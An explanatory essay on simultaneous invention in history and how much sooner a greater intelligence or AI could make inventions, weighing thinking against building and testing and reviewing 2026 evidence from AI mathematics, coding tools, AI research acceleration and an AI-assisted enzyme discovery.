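The Cold War lasted longer, and Soviet and American mathematics diverged during it. George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012), whose work Clancy also describes, documented the extent of this divergence in a study of what happened to American mathematicians after the Soviet Union collapsed. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov had built a school of probability from the 1930s onwards. His student Vladimir Arnold solved a famous problem as a teenager and founded the field of symplectic topology. American mathematicians did much less work in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest.

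The American statistician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet mathematician could help him, because mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems. After American and Soviet mathematicians came back into contact, Americans cited Soviet papers much more often.

But it isn't clear that most Soviet ideas were new to Americans, as they would have been if rediscovery were as rare as the figures for ordinary papers imply. Borjas and Doran found that the total number of papers and of citations to them changed little. Clancy suggests this may be because the most important ideas reached Americans anyway, through the many Soviet journals that American publishers were translating, or because Americans found those ideas independently.

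In Leningrad in 1939, Leonid Kantorovich worked out how a plywood factory should divide its work among different machines to maximize output. George Dantzig developed the same kind of mathematics, now called linear programming, for the US Air Force in 1947, without knowing of Kantorovich's work. Planners in American industry took it up in the 1950s, but Soviet officials showed little interest until later.

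Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow are another example. They independently proved that a large family of puzzles, including many about packing and scheduling, has hardest members, meaning that a quick method for solving any one of these would give a quick method for the whole family. Cook published in 1971 and Levin in 1973.

Both examples are famous partly because they match, so they have the same bias as Ogburn's list. As a fairer test, Clancy suggests taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that did not reach the West and counting how many had an American counterpart.

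### Farming and writing

No modern groups have been as isolated as the peoples of the Americas were from those of Europe, Africa and Asia. People reached the Americas from Asia well over 13,000 years ago, before anyone farmed. Apart from a few contacts such as the Norse voyages, the two populations seem to have had almost no influence on each other until 1492. Archaeologists have found separate origins of farming on both sides. The dates below are approximate and often change with new finds.

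| Region | Early crops | First crops, years ago | Separate origin of writing, years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| South-west Asia | Wheat, barley, lentils | 10,500 | 5,200 |
| China | Rice, millet | 9,000 | 3,200 |
| Mexico and Central America | Squash, maize | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| South America | Squash, later potatoes | 10,000 | None |
| New Guinea | Taro, bananas | 7,000 | None |
| Eastern North America | Squash, sunflowers | 5,000 | None |
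| Africa south of the Sahara | Sorghum, pearl millet | 5,000 | None in ancient times |

Several peoples started farming within the same 6,000 years, although modern humans had existed for about 300,000 years and gatherers must have known that seeds grow into plants. This timing would be a remarkable coincidence without a common cause. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger proposed one in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001).

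They argued that farming was impossible during the last ice age. The climate was cold and dry, and it swung sharply within decades or centuries, too fast for people who depended on a few crops to adapt. The air also held much less carbon dioxide, which plants need to grow. About 11,600 years ago the climate became warm and unusually stable, and carbon dioxide had risen by roughly a third.

Once farming was possible, groups that got more food from their land could outnumber and displace their neighbours. Richerson and his colleagues therefore expected farming to spread or arise almost everywhere it could work, given enough time.

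They rejected the older explanation that people began to farm when population growth made food scarce. A population that grows by 1% a year multiplies a thousandfold in about 700 years, so hunters and gatherers could have filled a region many times over during the ice age. Scarcity was therefore not new 11,600 years ago and can't explain why farming began then.

The climate argument explains well why nobody farmed much earlier, but it has two difficulties. The climate was also warm about 125,000 years ago, and there is no sign of farming then, so a good climate was not enough. Defenders reply that people at that time may not yet have had the necessary tools and customs. Some archaeologists also think that people by the Sea of Galilee grew a little wild grain about 23,000 years ago, in the middle of the ice age. If so, small-scale farming was possible even then, though nobody there kept it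 up.

The argument is a weaker guide to how long each region would take to domesticate crops. People in south-west Asia had domesticated crops about 1,000 years after the climate settled, while those in eastern North America took more than 6,000. Richerson and his colleagues thought suitable plants were rarer in some places, and that crops and social customs changed slowly. In the terms used for machines, the climate may have set the possible date, but the wait after it differed between regions by thousands of years.

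Writing arose separately at least three times, in Mesopotamia, in China, and in Mexico and Central America. It may have arisen a fourth time in Egypt, though scribes there may have got the idea from Mesopotamia. In the first three places it appeared between five and eight thousand years after people began growing crops, in societies with large settlements and powerful rulers. This gives some support to Kelly's claim that inventions came in a set order on separate continents. But the order partly follows from the prerequisites, because people without a food surplus can't support scribes. Farming also doesn't always lead to cities or writing, since the people of New Guinea farmed for 7,000 years without developing either.

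The earliest uses of writing also differed. Mesopotamian officials kept accounts of grain, beer and livestock. The oldest Chinese writing that survives in quantity records questions that kings put to their ancestors, though people may also have written on bamboo that has rotted. Much of the early writing in Mexico gives dates and names. The Incas ran an empire of perhaps ten million people without writing of this kind and kept their records on knotted cords.

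### The wheel in the Americas

People in Europe and western Asia had carts by about 5,500 years ago, and the cart spread so quickly that archaeologists can't tell where it began. Nobody in the Americas is known to have built one before Europeans arrived. But at least 1,000 years ago, people in Mexico made small clay animals that rolled on wheels and axles, so they had the idea of the wheel and could make it work at that size.

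The usual explanation is that people in ancient Mexico had no animals to pull a cart. Horses had died out in the Americas around the end of the ice age, and llamas lived far to the south and are too small to haul heavy loads. If so, the cart lacked a prerequisite, and its absence fits the argument from simultaneous invention quite well. This can't be the whole explanation, because a person can push a wheelbarrow. Yet the wheelbarrow wasn't obvious elsewhere either. The Chinese used it by about the second century AD, but it became common in Europe only around the thirteenth, thousands of years after Europeans had carts. Porters and canoes may have worked well enough in Mexico that nobody felt a need for wheelbarrows.

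### Shared problems and chosen ones

Isolated groups have most often reached the same result when they already had the same problem and few solutions were possible. Everybody needs food, any reactor physicist has to count neutrons, and a large government has to keep records. Armies and computer networks both had trouble distributing encryption keys, a problem most experts thought could not be solved. The second group was still often years behind, by three to five years in cryptography and by thousands in farming.

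Results recur much less reliably when people choose their own problems, as Soviet mathematicians did. The inventor Jay Walker, whose company thinks up ideas to patent, told Kelly about a roughly similar pattern in commercial invention. He said that someone else had probably already thought of every idea for a tool in crowded fields such as online shopping, about a third of the ideas in gaming, and few of the ideas for complex systems in unusual areas. These are only Walker's estimates, and his competitors were not isolated from him.

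People differ most in what they do with a result. In 1941 Konrad Zuse had a working computer in Berlin, controlled by a program on punched tape, while British and American engineers were building theirs for other purposes. According to Kelly, hardly anyone in Britain or America noticed Zuse's machine for decades. He also says Westinghouse, which owned the Paris laboratory where Mataré and Welker made their transistor, saw no market for it in France and closed the laboratory.

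## How much sooner would a greater intelligence have made these inventions?

In 1886 Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, both in their early twenties and working on different continents, found the same way of making aluminium. Since both men found it, finding it didn't take a rare genius, given the chemistry of the time. Cases like this suggest that a greater intelligence, human or artificial, would have made most inventions only slightly sooner.

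### Why the gain might be small

Three countries had pulse radar within about six months of each other, and three groups built cavity magnetrons within about three years. When able people repeatedly finish this close together, a shortage of ability probably isn't what delayed the invention. They lacked a part, a material or a fact, and a cleverer inventor would have had to wait for it too. That inventor could have shortened only the time between its arrival and the first working version.

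Whittle, for example, thought of his turbojet in late 1929, about as soon as anyone could have built one, so a more intelligent inventor would have had the idea hardly any sooner. It then took seven years to find money and build the engine.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, cite the simultaneous inventions of Hall and Héroult, Whittle and von Ohain, and Bell and Gray to argue that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place. They add the recent case of the language model GPT-4. From the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, they infer that enough computing power to train it first existed around 2020, about two years before OpenAI trained it in 2022.

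They still expect full automation to start an unprecedented age of invention, and they conclude that people can delay a technology but can't choose to do without it. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in both conclusions.

If inventions already follow their prerequisites quickly, AI can greatly speed up invention only by speeding up the prerequisites too. Erdil and Besiroglu accepted this in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that better reasoning alone would not accelerate technology very much because materials, supply chains and markets have to improve along with it. Erdil gave the example of the aeroplane, which he thought may have depended on better ways of smelting metal.

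Their historical evidence is weaker than it looks. They include the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made, but archaeologists have found no carts in the ancient Americas, only small wheeled figures. In a reply for the Cosmos Institute, Luke Drago agrees that when a new technology suggests the next step, many people will see it at once, but he denies that a problem usually has only one solution. The radar programmes support him, since their wavelengths ranged from about 50 cm to 15 m.

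The claim that inventions come soon after they become possible is also doubtful in its own best case, because Hall and Héroult independently invented the same aluminum-smelting process in the same year, about fifteen years after practical dynamos had made it possible.

### Inventors with the same blind spots

The people who independently made the same invention at about the same time were all human, and many had similar training and made the same mistakes. Bell Labs normally stripped the oxide off its silicon because its engineers thought the oxide was contaminated. Most magnetron experts thought dividing the anode into more than four segments was useless, so they had no reason to try many segments with a large cathode. Ellis recalled that everyone at GCHQ assumed secret communication needed a shared key.

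When inventors all make the same mistake, they are delayed by about the same amount and can still tie. The cavity magnetron, for example, probably reached high power about three years later than it could have. The tie between the three teams doesn't show how soon someone without the mistaken belief would have succeeded.

That is a sound objection to the argument from ties, but it doesn't show that a greater intelligence would have gained much. Clifford Cocks later recalled that he needed only about half an hour to find his encryption method once a colleague had told him about the problem. The problem had gone unsolved for almost four years until it reached someone with the right mathematics, and his intelligence was within the human range.

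Much depends on how useful ability beyond that range would be. People who expect it to be very useful often point to apes, whose brains differ only modestly from ours but who have almost no technology. In the interview with Patel, Erdil answered that humans pulled ahead mainly because language and culture let them learn from one another. He thought a person who had never learned to survive in a desert would do only slightly better there than a lion. If he is right, the leap from apes to humans is a poor guide to the next one, because AI systems already learn from nearly everything people have written. Patel disagreed, because AI systems might share and copy knowledge in ways that people can't.

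*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives another reason to expect a smaller gain from greater intelligence. They think there are few real tasks in which people fall as far short of the best possible performance as they do in chess. For instance, they think that chance limits how well anyone can forecast events and that skilled people are already near that limit. This may not apply to invention. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the limit for invention, and the shared mistakes show that inventors were often well below it.

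Ability matters within the human range. Patel asked what would happen if the world gained a million people like the mathematician John von Neumann instead of a million ordinary people. Erdil, who is sceptical about how much reasoning alone can achieve, agreed that the von Neumanns would increase economic growth much more.

### Five links of ten years

The argument from ties applies to one invention at a time, but most prerequisites are themselves inventions. Suppose a machine depends on a chain of five inventions, and each must work before anyone can start on the next. Each takes ten years, four to work out what to make and six to build and test it.

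| | Thought, per link | Building and testing, per link | All five links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human inventors | 4 years | 6 years | 50 years |
| Instant thought | None | 6 years | 30 years |
| Better design cuts building and testing to a third | 4 years | 2 years | 30 years |
| Both | None | 2 years | 10 years |

If thinking took no time, each step would take four years less, and the last invention would arrive twenty years early. Faster thinking alone can't make this chain more than 1.7 times as fast, however intelligent the thinker. Making it five times as fast would require faster building and testing too.

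MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that once AI can stand in for human researchers, a century of technological progress could happen in about a decade. They think this is likely even if computing power stops growing and AI systems don't improve their own software, mainly because of the amount of thinking AI could do. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, estimates that the cognitive labour of AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year.

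Fitting a century of progress into a decade is a tenfold speed-up, which would finish the five links in five years. Even if thinking took no time, the building and testing at each link would have to take one year instead of six. A huge number of thinkers could run tests side by side, but they couldn't start a test that depended on the result of the last one. The prediction is therefore easiest to believe for fields with little to build. According to an analysis summarised by Clark (2026), by August 2026 AI had greatly sped up the discovery of security flaws in software, though it had helped mathematics only a little.

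The example also assumes a single chain, but real inventions have several branches of prerequisites. Compact radar needed both short-wave valves and better cathode-ray tubes. Suppose the fifty-year chain shrinks to ten years, but another branch takes forty because an industry has to grow first, as broadcasting and television did. The machine then arrives only ten years early.

The gains could grow along a chain of inventions if the inventions improve the inventor, as better AI software might. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, says the crucial quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much thinking ability an AI gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He thinks this return could be high enough for an explosion in ability. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that the growth assumptions behind such an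 explosion lack support. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, and that one slow process can hold back the rest.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), another Forethought paper, examines how long each cycle from better AI to still better AI takes. Earlier models left out this time, which turns out to matter a great deal. For example, if building and testing each of the five links takes at least two years, all five take at least ten years, even if the inventor's ability becomes unlimited after the first.

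*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates the feedback loops in which AI improves AI by how much physical work they involve. AI could improve AI software quickly because there is nothing to manufacture. Better chip designs would take longer because factories have to make the chips, and producing more chips would take longest because it needs new factories.

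### Fewer experiments and ways round a missing part

A mind that needed fewer experiments could shorten the building and testing as well as the thinking. Yudkowsky illustrated this in *That Alien Message* (2008), a story in his essay collection Read the Sequences. People on Earth receive a message from the stars at one bit per second. Within five hours they notice that it nearly repeats itself after 16,384 bits, and they start using small differences between the repeats to work out how the bits form a picture. He thinks a large team of cryptographers and physicists could get from one or two such pictures to principles as basic as Galileo's law of falling bodies. By that standard, even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently, though he used it better than other physicists.

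Scientists have overlooked evidence they already had, as Goss did when he missed the ratios in his peas. Cockcroft and Walton could probably have split nuclei two years earlier, without building anything new, if they had looked for the right kind of radiation.

Good judgement can save more experiments when better theory is available. Suppose only one of 1,000 candidate materials will work as a lamp filament, and a workshop can test one a week. Finding it by testing in random order takes almost ten years on average. If theory narrows the choice to fifty materials, the search takes about six months.

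Each test also takes time. A lamp that has to last 1,000 hours needs about six weeks of testing at its normal voltage. But the life of a tungsten lamp falls roughly as the thirteenth power of the voltage, so an engineer can run it at 20% above normal and finish the test in about four days. This shortcut works only because other engineers have measured the lives of many lamps at different voltages.

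Erdil doubts that abstract reasoning can do as much as many people think, because the real world has so much detail that someone has to go and look at it. For example, the museum's team found the badly shaped cam in Babbage's engine only by building the machine.

AI research provides a little evidence. Patel described a survey in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked AI researchers how they would manage with a thirtieth of their computing power, which they use mostly for experiments. They expected to make about a third of their normal progress. If they were right, choosing experiments carefully makes up for much of the loss. Erdil objected that each researcher was imagining a cut for themselves alone. They would still learn from colleagues who had their full computing power, so the answers don't show what would happen if the whole field had a thirtieth as much.

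A clever design can also avoid the need for a missing part, as Watt's pivoted bars and Franz's air-cooled blades did. Cockcroft used Gamow's theory to work out that he did not need millions of volts.

But some obstacles have no workaround. After Bardeen explained why Shockley's version of Lilienfeld's transistor had failed, it took roughly fourteen years for anyone to make one work.

The table shows what accounted for the delay in six of the cases. The last column is a judgement of how much time someone with the same facts and better reasoning could have saved.

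| Invention | Delay | What filled it | Saving from better thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall–Héroult process | About 15 years after practical dynamos | Nobody had found how to use cryolite with the cheaper current | Probably most of it |
| Encryption by multiplying primes | Almost 4 years after Ellis's proof | The right mathematician hadn't seen the problem | Nearly all |
| High-power cavity magnetron | About 3 years after the Leningrad design | A mistaken belief about the number of segments | Nearly all |
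| Whittle's turbojet | More than 7 years after the idea | Lack of money, then 13 months of building | Little |
| Lilienfeld's type of transistor | About 14 years after Bardeen's explanation | Learning to make a well-behaved surface | Some |
| Boulton and Watt's large boring mill | Almost 3 years after the first trial | Curing the vibration by trial and error | Some |

The historical cases support the assumption of instant thought better than the assumption that building and testing would take a third as long. In three of the six cases, people had what they needed but took years to see how to use it. Better designs saved a lot of building in a few others, such as Cockcroft's, but nothing suggests that they could reliably do so at every step. Thirty years is therefore a better guess than ten for a chain like the one in the example. That guess still depends on thought taking up 40% of the time,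 and in Whittle's case it took far less.

### Problems that few people worked on

The longest delays in invention mostly involved problems that hardly anyone was trying to solve. Hot-air balloons were possible for decades before the Montgolfiers, and Mendel's experiments needed little more than a garden and patience. If Clancy's estimates for ordinary research are right, an idea that a scientist drops will probably still be unpublished twenty years later. A mind that looked at every neglected problem could remove many of these delays at once.

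Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes this case for biology in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He argues that a small number of researchers make most of the important discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters. He also thinks many discoveries could have come years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

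CRISPR is a less clear case than Amodei makes it sound. Japanese researchers noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, but nobody knew what they did. Around 2005 several groups found that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which they could discover only because other biologists had sequenced those viruses. In 2007 an experiment confirmed that the sequences protect bacteria against viruses. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed in June 2012 how to direct the system to cut a chosen piece of DNA, and Virginijus Šikšnys's team in Lithuania independently published similar work that September.

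So the 25 years covered several steps, and at least one had to wait for data. A greater intelligence might still have saved several years, because nobody proposed the match with viruses as soon as the sequences were available. We can't infer from the short gap in 2012 how long the earlier steps took.

Neglected problems offer the best chance of saving a lot of time, but mostly through more attention rather than greater intelligence. Goss might have found Mendel's ratios if he had counted his peas, and a good wheelwright could have built Drais's two-wheeler. Avoiding those delays required more people looking at more problems, and ordinary people would have been enough. AI could supply that attention cheaply without being cleverer than anyone, though a cleverer mind would be better at guessing which neglected problems matter.

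Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that this approach is limited by the need to divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results. The author thinks that in the past research was short of researchers more often than of ways to organise them, but that this could reverse if automation made the supply of researchers grow very quickly. Searching many separate problems needs less coordination than building one complicated machine, so this limit probably matters less for neglected ideas than for engines.

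### The slowest task

Economists describe the difference between thinking and building in terms of complements, inputs that are much more useful together than apart. Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little from hiring more pilots. He similarly proposes measuring the "marginal returns" of intelligence, the extra benefit from a little more of it when everything else stays fixed.

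In a common formula for combining inputs, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose thought and physical work count equally and physical work stays fixed. With an elasticity of one half, a hundred times as much thought almost doubles output, and no amount of thought can more than double it. With an elasticity of one, the same increase raises output tenfold, and further increases can raise it without limit. The chain of five links behaves like the first case, because building takes the same time however fast the thinking becomes.

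In the interview with Patel, Erdil and Besiroglu discussed two versions of this objection to rapid growth. One comes from the economist William Baumol, who noticed that when some industries become much more productive than others, the slow ones take up a growing share of spending and hold back the economy. The economist Tyler Cowen makes a similar argument about AI. The other is the O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. It multiplies together how well workers do each task, so one failure can ruin the whole result.

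Erdil and Besiroglu accept that bottlenecks are real but think that economists who raise them rarely put numbers on them. To predict a limit on growth, someone has to identify the slow tasks and estimate how much of the economy they cover and how hard they are to replace. Besiroglu also pointed out that the O-ring model is less restrictive than its supporters suppose. Because it multiplies tasks together, improving some of them raises output without limit as long as none of the others falls to zero. The objection about missing numbers is fair, but it applies equally to people who predict large gains, because nobody has good estimates of these numbers for invention.

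Amodei guesses that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He finds it implausible that intelligence would transform the world almost instantly, because experiments on cells and animals run at a fixed speed and many have to wait for earlier results. Some projects may therefore have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence could reduce. But he also finds it implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, and expects it to find ways round many of these limits over time.

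That is about as large as MacAskill and Moorhouse's speed-up, and it also depends on making experiments much quicker. He suggests ways to do this, such as laboratory methods that replace some trials on live animals, but the tenfold figure is an informed guess.

He also expected diminishing returns to intelligence to make AI's self-improvement less dramatic than people might imagine. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objected that Amodei gave no reason for AI to stay near the level of the best humans for years. Amodei used the same definition of powerful AI, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which covers the risks. By then he thought AI was already speeding up the development of its successors. Multiples can't settle this disagreement, because nobody of more than human ability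 has ever taken part in one.

### Sooner, never, or never used

Making an invention sooner, making one that people would have missed, and putting an invention to use are different achievements. Multiples are evidence only about the first. Ogburn's list includes only inventions that humans made, so it has no information about inventions they missed.

In the model with a constant success rate, the first two differ only in degree. If humans would take 1,000 years on average to make an invention, they will probably not make it within any period people care about. An inventor a hundred times as productive as all of them combined would make it in about ten years on average. A greater intelligence would then gain most on Simonton's "nulltons", the discoveries nobody makes. Some of them might also be beyond human understanding. Besiroglu expects many future inventions to be like this, and said he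 would happily enjoy the benefits without understanding them.

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about how AI is used. They separate the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns methods into products, adoption by individuals and firms, and diffusion through society. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit. In medicine, a tool that had looked accurate in its maker's tests missed two-thirds of the cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when hospitals used it. In a presentation at the World Bank, Narayanan said that factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the factories, which took several decades. In September 2025, the two restated their case in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, writing that benefits and risks come when people deploy AI, even if AI learns to improve itself.

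AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that people already use general chatbots for serious work, including in medicine, without waiting for institutions to approve them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, from 2026, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Both replies somewhat weaken a prediction about how fast people will take up AI, but they do less to weaken the general point that an invention can work long before it has much effect. Thomson's air-filled tyre of 1845 found few buyers for 40 years, and Mendel's results went unused for 35 years.

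Use also affects when the next invention is made, because many prerequisites become available only when people buy them in quantity. Edison's lamp was little use in homes without electricity, so he also built power stations, and cheap current helped other inventors. Radar engineers benefited from valves made for radio and television.

In the five-link example, suppose that each of the first four inventions must spend three years in use before anyone can start on the next. The human total rises from 50 years to 62. With instant thought and faster building, the total rises from 10 years to 22, so the chain is less than three times as fast as the human one, instead of five times.

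## What have AI systems that do research shown about these limits?

The time a greater intelligence could save depends on how much of each wait is spent thinking. AI systems now do some research themselves, in fields that need very different amounts of physical work. A mathematical proof needs almost none, while a discovery in biology usually needs a laboratory.

### Open problems in mathematics

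The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems that nobody has solved. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who runs a website that catalogues them, picked the 68 conjectures he thought most difficult and interesting among those still open in August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. The models had no internet access and had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

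A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 problems, and the other four models settled none. Further attempts with Astra, some with bigger budgets, raised the total to five. The first round cost about $20,000 and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, so the last three solutions were much more expensive than the first two.

One of the five is a problem that Erdős dated to 1931. It asks how small the largest number in a set of a given size can be if every selection from the set has a different total. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, and Erdős conjectured that the largest number could not be smaller than theirs by more than a fixed factor. Astra proved that it can be smaller by any factor if the set is large enough. The proof uses linear algebra, which mathematicians had long before 1931. Bloom calls Astra's answer to another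 of the five, about colouring infinite networks, elementary, meaning that it needs no advanced theory. For that problem at least, mathematicians probably had everything they needed except the idea.

Nobody can rerun history, but researchers can rerun an AI model. Adamczewski and Bloom repeated most of the problems.

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Distinct arguments |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | 3 |
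| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None |

The problems clearly differ in difficulty for this model, even though the attempts had different budgets and the counts of distinct arguments come from a quick first look. Overall, 14 of the 192 attempts succeeded, about 7%. If every conjecture had that chance of being solved, the model's six successes in six attempts at No. 74 would have had a probability of roughly one in 7 million. The long tail in Merton's list suggested that human discoveries also differ in difficulty.

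Six runs of one model share the same training and presumably the same blind spots, so they are not six independent inventors. But they show that a solver able to reach a result may reach it by several routes, as people did with radar and the jet engine.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page for a benchmark of 68 conjectures, lists 17 as solved by 29 October, many of them in this release.

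Seventeen out of 68 is a more useful figure than 722 because Bloom fixed his 68 problems beforehand. A list of successes, like Ogburn's list of multiples, gives no success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about claims of success: "Successes are announced and failures are not." In under three months, a quarter of Bloom's problems were solved and 51 were not, though all of them need only thought.

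The 68 may be unrepresentative in another way. Bloom points out that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure, and that their solutions were slight changes to familiar techniques. Ordinary mathematicians would probably have solved those problems if they had given them more attention. Most problems on his list had already received decades of attention, so solutions to them are better evidence that ability matters.

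In late November, *AI #196*, an issue of thezvi's weekly newsletter, reported second-hand that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. Anthropic reportedly cut the original Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A computer can check a proof of that length, but people still have to find the ideas in it before they can use them elsewhere. Bloom describes even the much shorter Erdős proofs as not yet "digested".

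### Code that nobody ships

Writing software needs no laboratory either, but people still have to review, test and release a program, and others have to want it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who had started using AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a programmer's code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Agents that programmers direct as they go brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

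The gains shrank at each later stage. According to MIT Sloan, developers who used AI had 50% more projects and 30% more releases. New apps became somewhat more common in the four app stores the researchers examined, but total app use did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. With that value, equal weights and fixed human effort, the formula from the last section implies that unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26%. That is close to the 30% rise in releases, though the equal weights are my simplification.

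The estimate describes teams as they were organised when the researchers collected the data. Software firms may gain more once they reorganise testing and review around AI, as factories did once their owners redesigned them for electric motors. The flat use of apps reflects a different limit, since people have only so many hours to spend on them, and it is weak evidence of how fast anyone could invent things.

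### AI research and its computers

AI research is more like engineering than mathematics, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. These tests need a lot of computing power but no workshop.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that number very uncertain.

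Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their own gains, saying in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. If the polls are even roughly right, the difference between 12 times and 2 times fits the pattern in software, where large gains on one task became small gains overall.

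METR's estimate could be too high. Its measure covers tasks that are easy to grade, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed over half of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply sped up the growth of the computing power it uses to train models. But companies also use computing power to test ideas before a big training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would also buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting the computing power used for experiments, he estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

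He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If labour and computing for experiments had both grown 1.9 times, progress would have grown 1.9 times as well. Labour alone would have raised progress 1.42 times, which is 47% of that gain. The weak point is the assumption that Anthropic increased its computing for experiments in step with its labour, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives.

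In this formula, which has an elasticity of one, ten times as much research labour on the same computers would make progress about 3.5 times as fast. If AI research behaved like Demirer's software developers instead, the gain would be at most about a quarter. Nobody outside the companies knows which is closer to the truth, and forecasts depend heavily on the answer.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI roughly doubling the pace of progress. The company told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

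A doubling does not by itself show that the acceleration will compound. Suppose a better model makes research 10% faster, but finding the next improvement takes 15% more work. Each round then takes about 5% longer than the one before, even though AI speeds up research every time. If the next improvement took only 5% more work, each round would be shorter. One year of faster progress could happen in either case. METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind several times about possible obstacles and had no confidence in that conclusion.

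OpenAI aims to have a model that can advance AI research by March 2028 and says it is making "strong progress", but it has not published an assessment comparable to Anthropic's.

### An enzyme system in viruses

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced a biological discovery that it credited to Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a string of short repeated sequences in viruses that infect bacteria. The string sits beside the genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein, an arrangement that looks like CRISPR.

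Anthropic said the search would have taken an expert weeks or months. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* explains that human scientists did the laboratory experiments and that in October nobody yet knew what the system does. If a search takes six weeks and the laboratory work takes a year, cutting the search to a day shortens the project by only a tenth.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that most recent discoveries made with AI have been in areas where checking is relatively fast. According to the company, Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 chosen targets and succeeded with 14. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside laboratories did the testing. Good design can reduce the number of proteins a laboratory has to make, but the laboratory still has to make some.

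A few days after Anthropic's enzyme announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years. According to his account in the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he first came across them in 2022, and his group recognised the repeated sequences more than a year before the announcement. The group had not published the work, but it had used Claude for three years, and Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes.

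Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user's conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre doubted that the agents could have found such rare enzymes so quickly without help, though he acknowledged that "coincidences happen". There is no public evidence that his drafts reached the agents.

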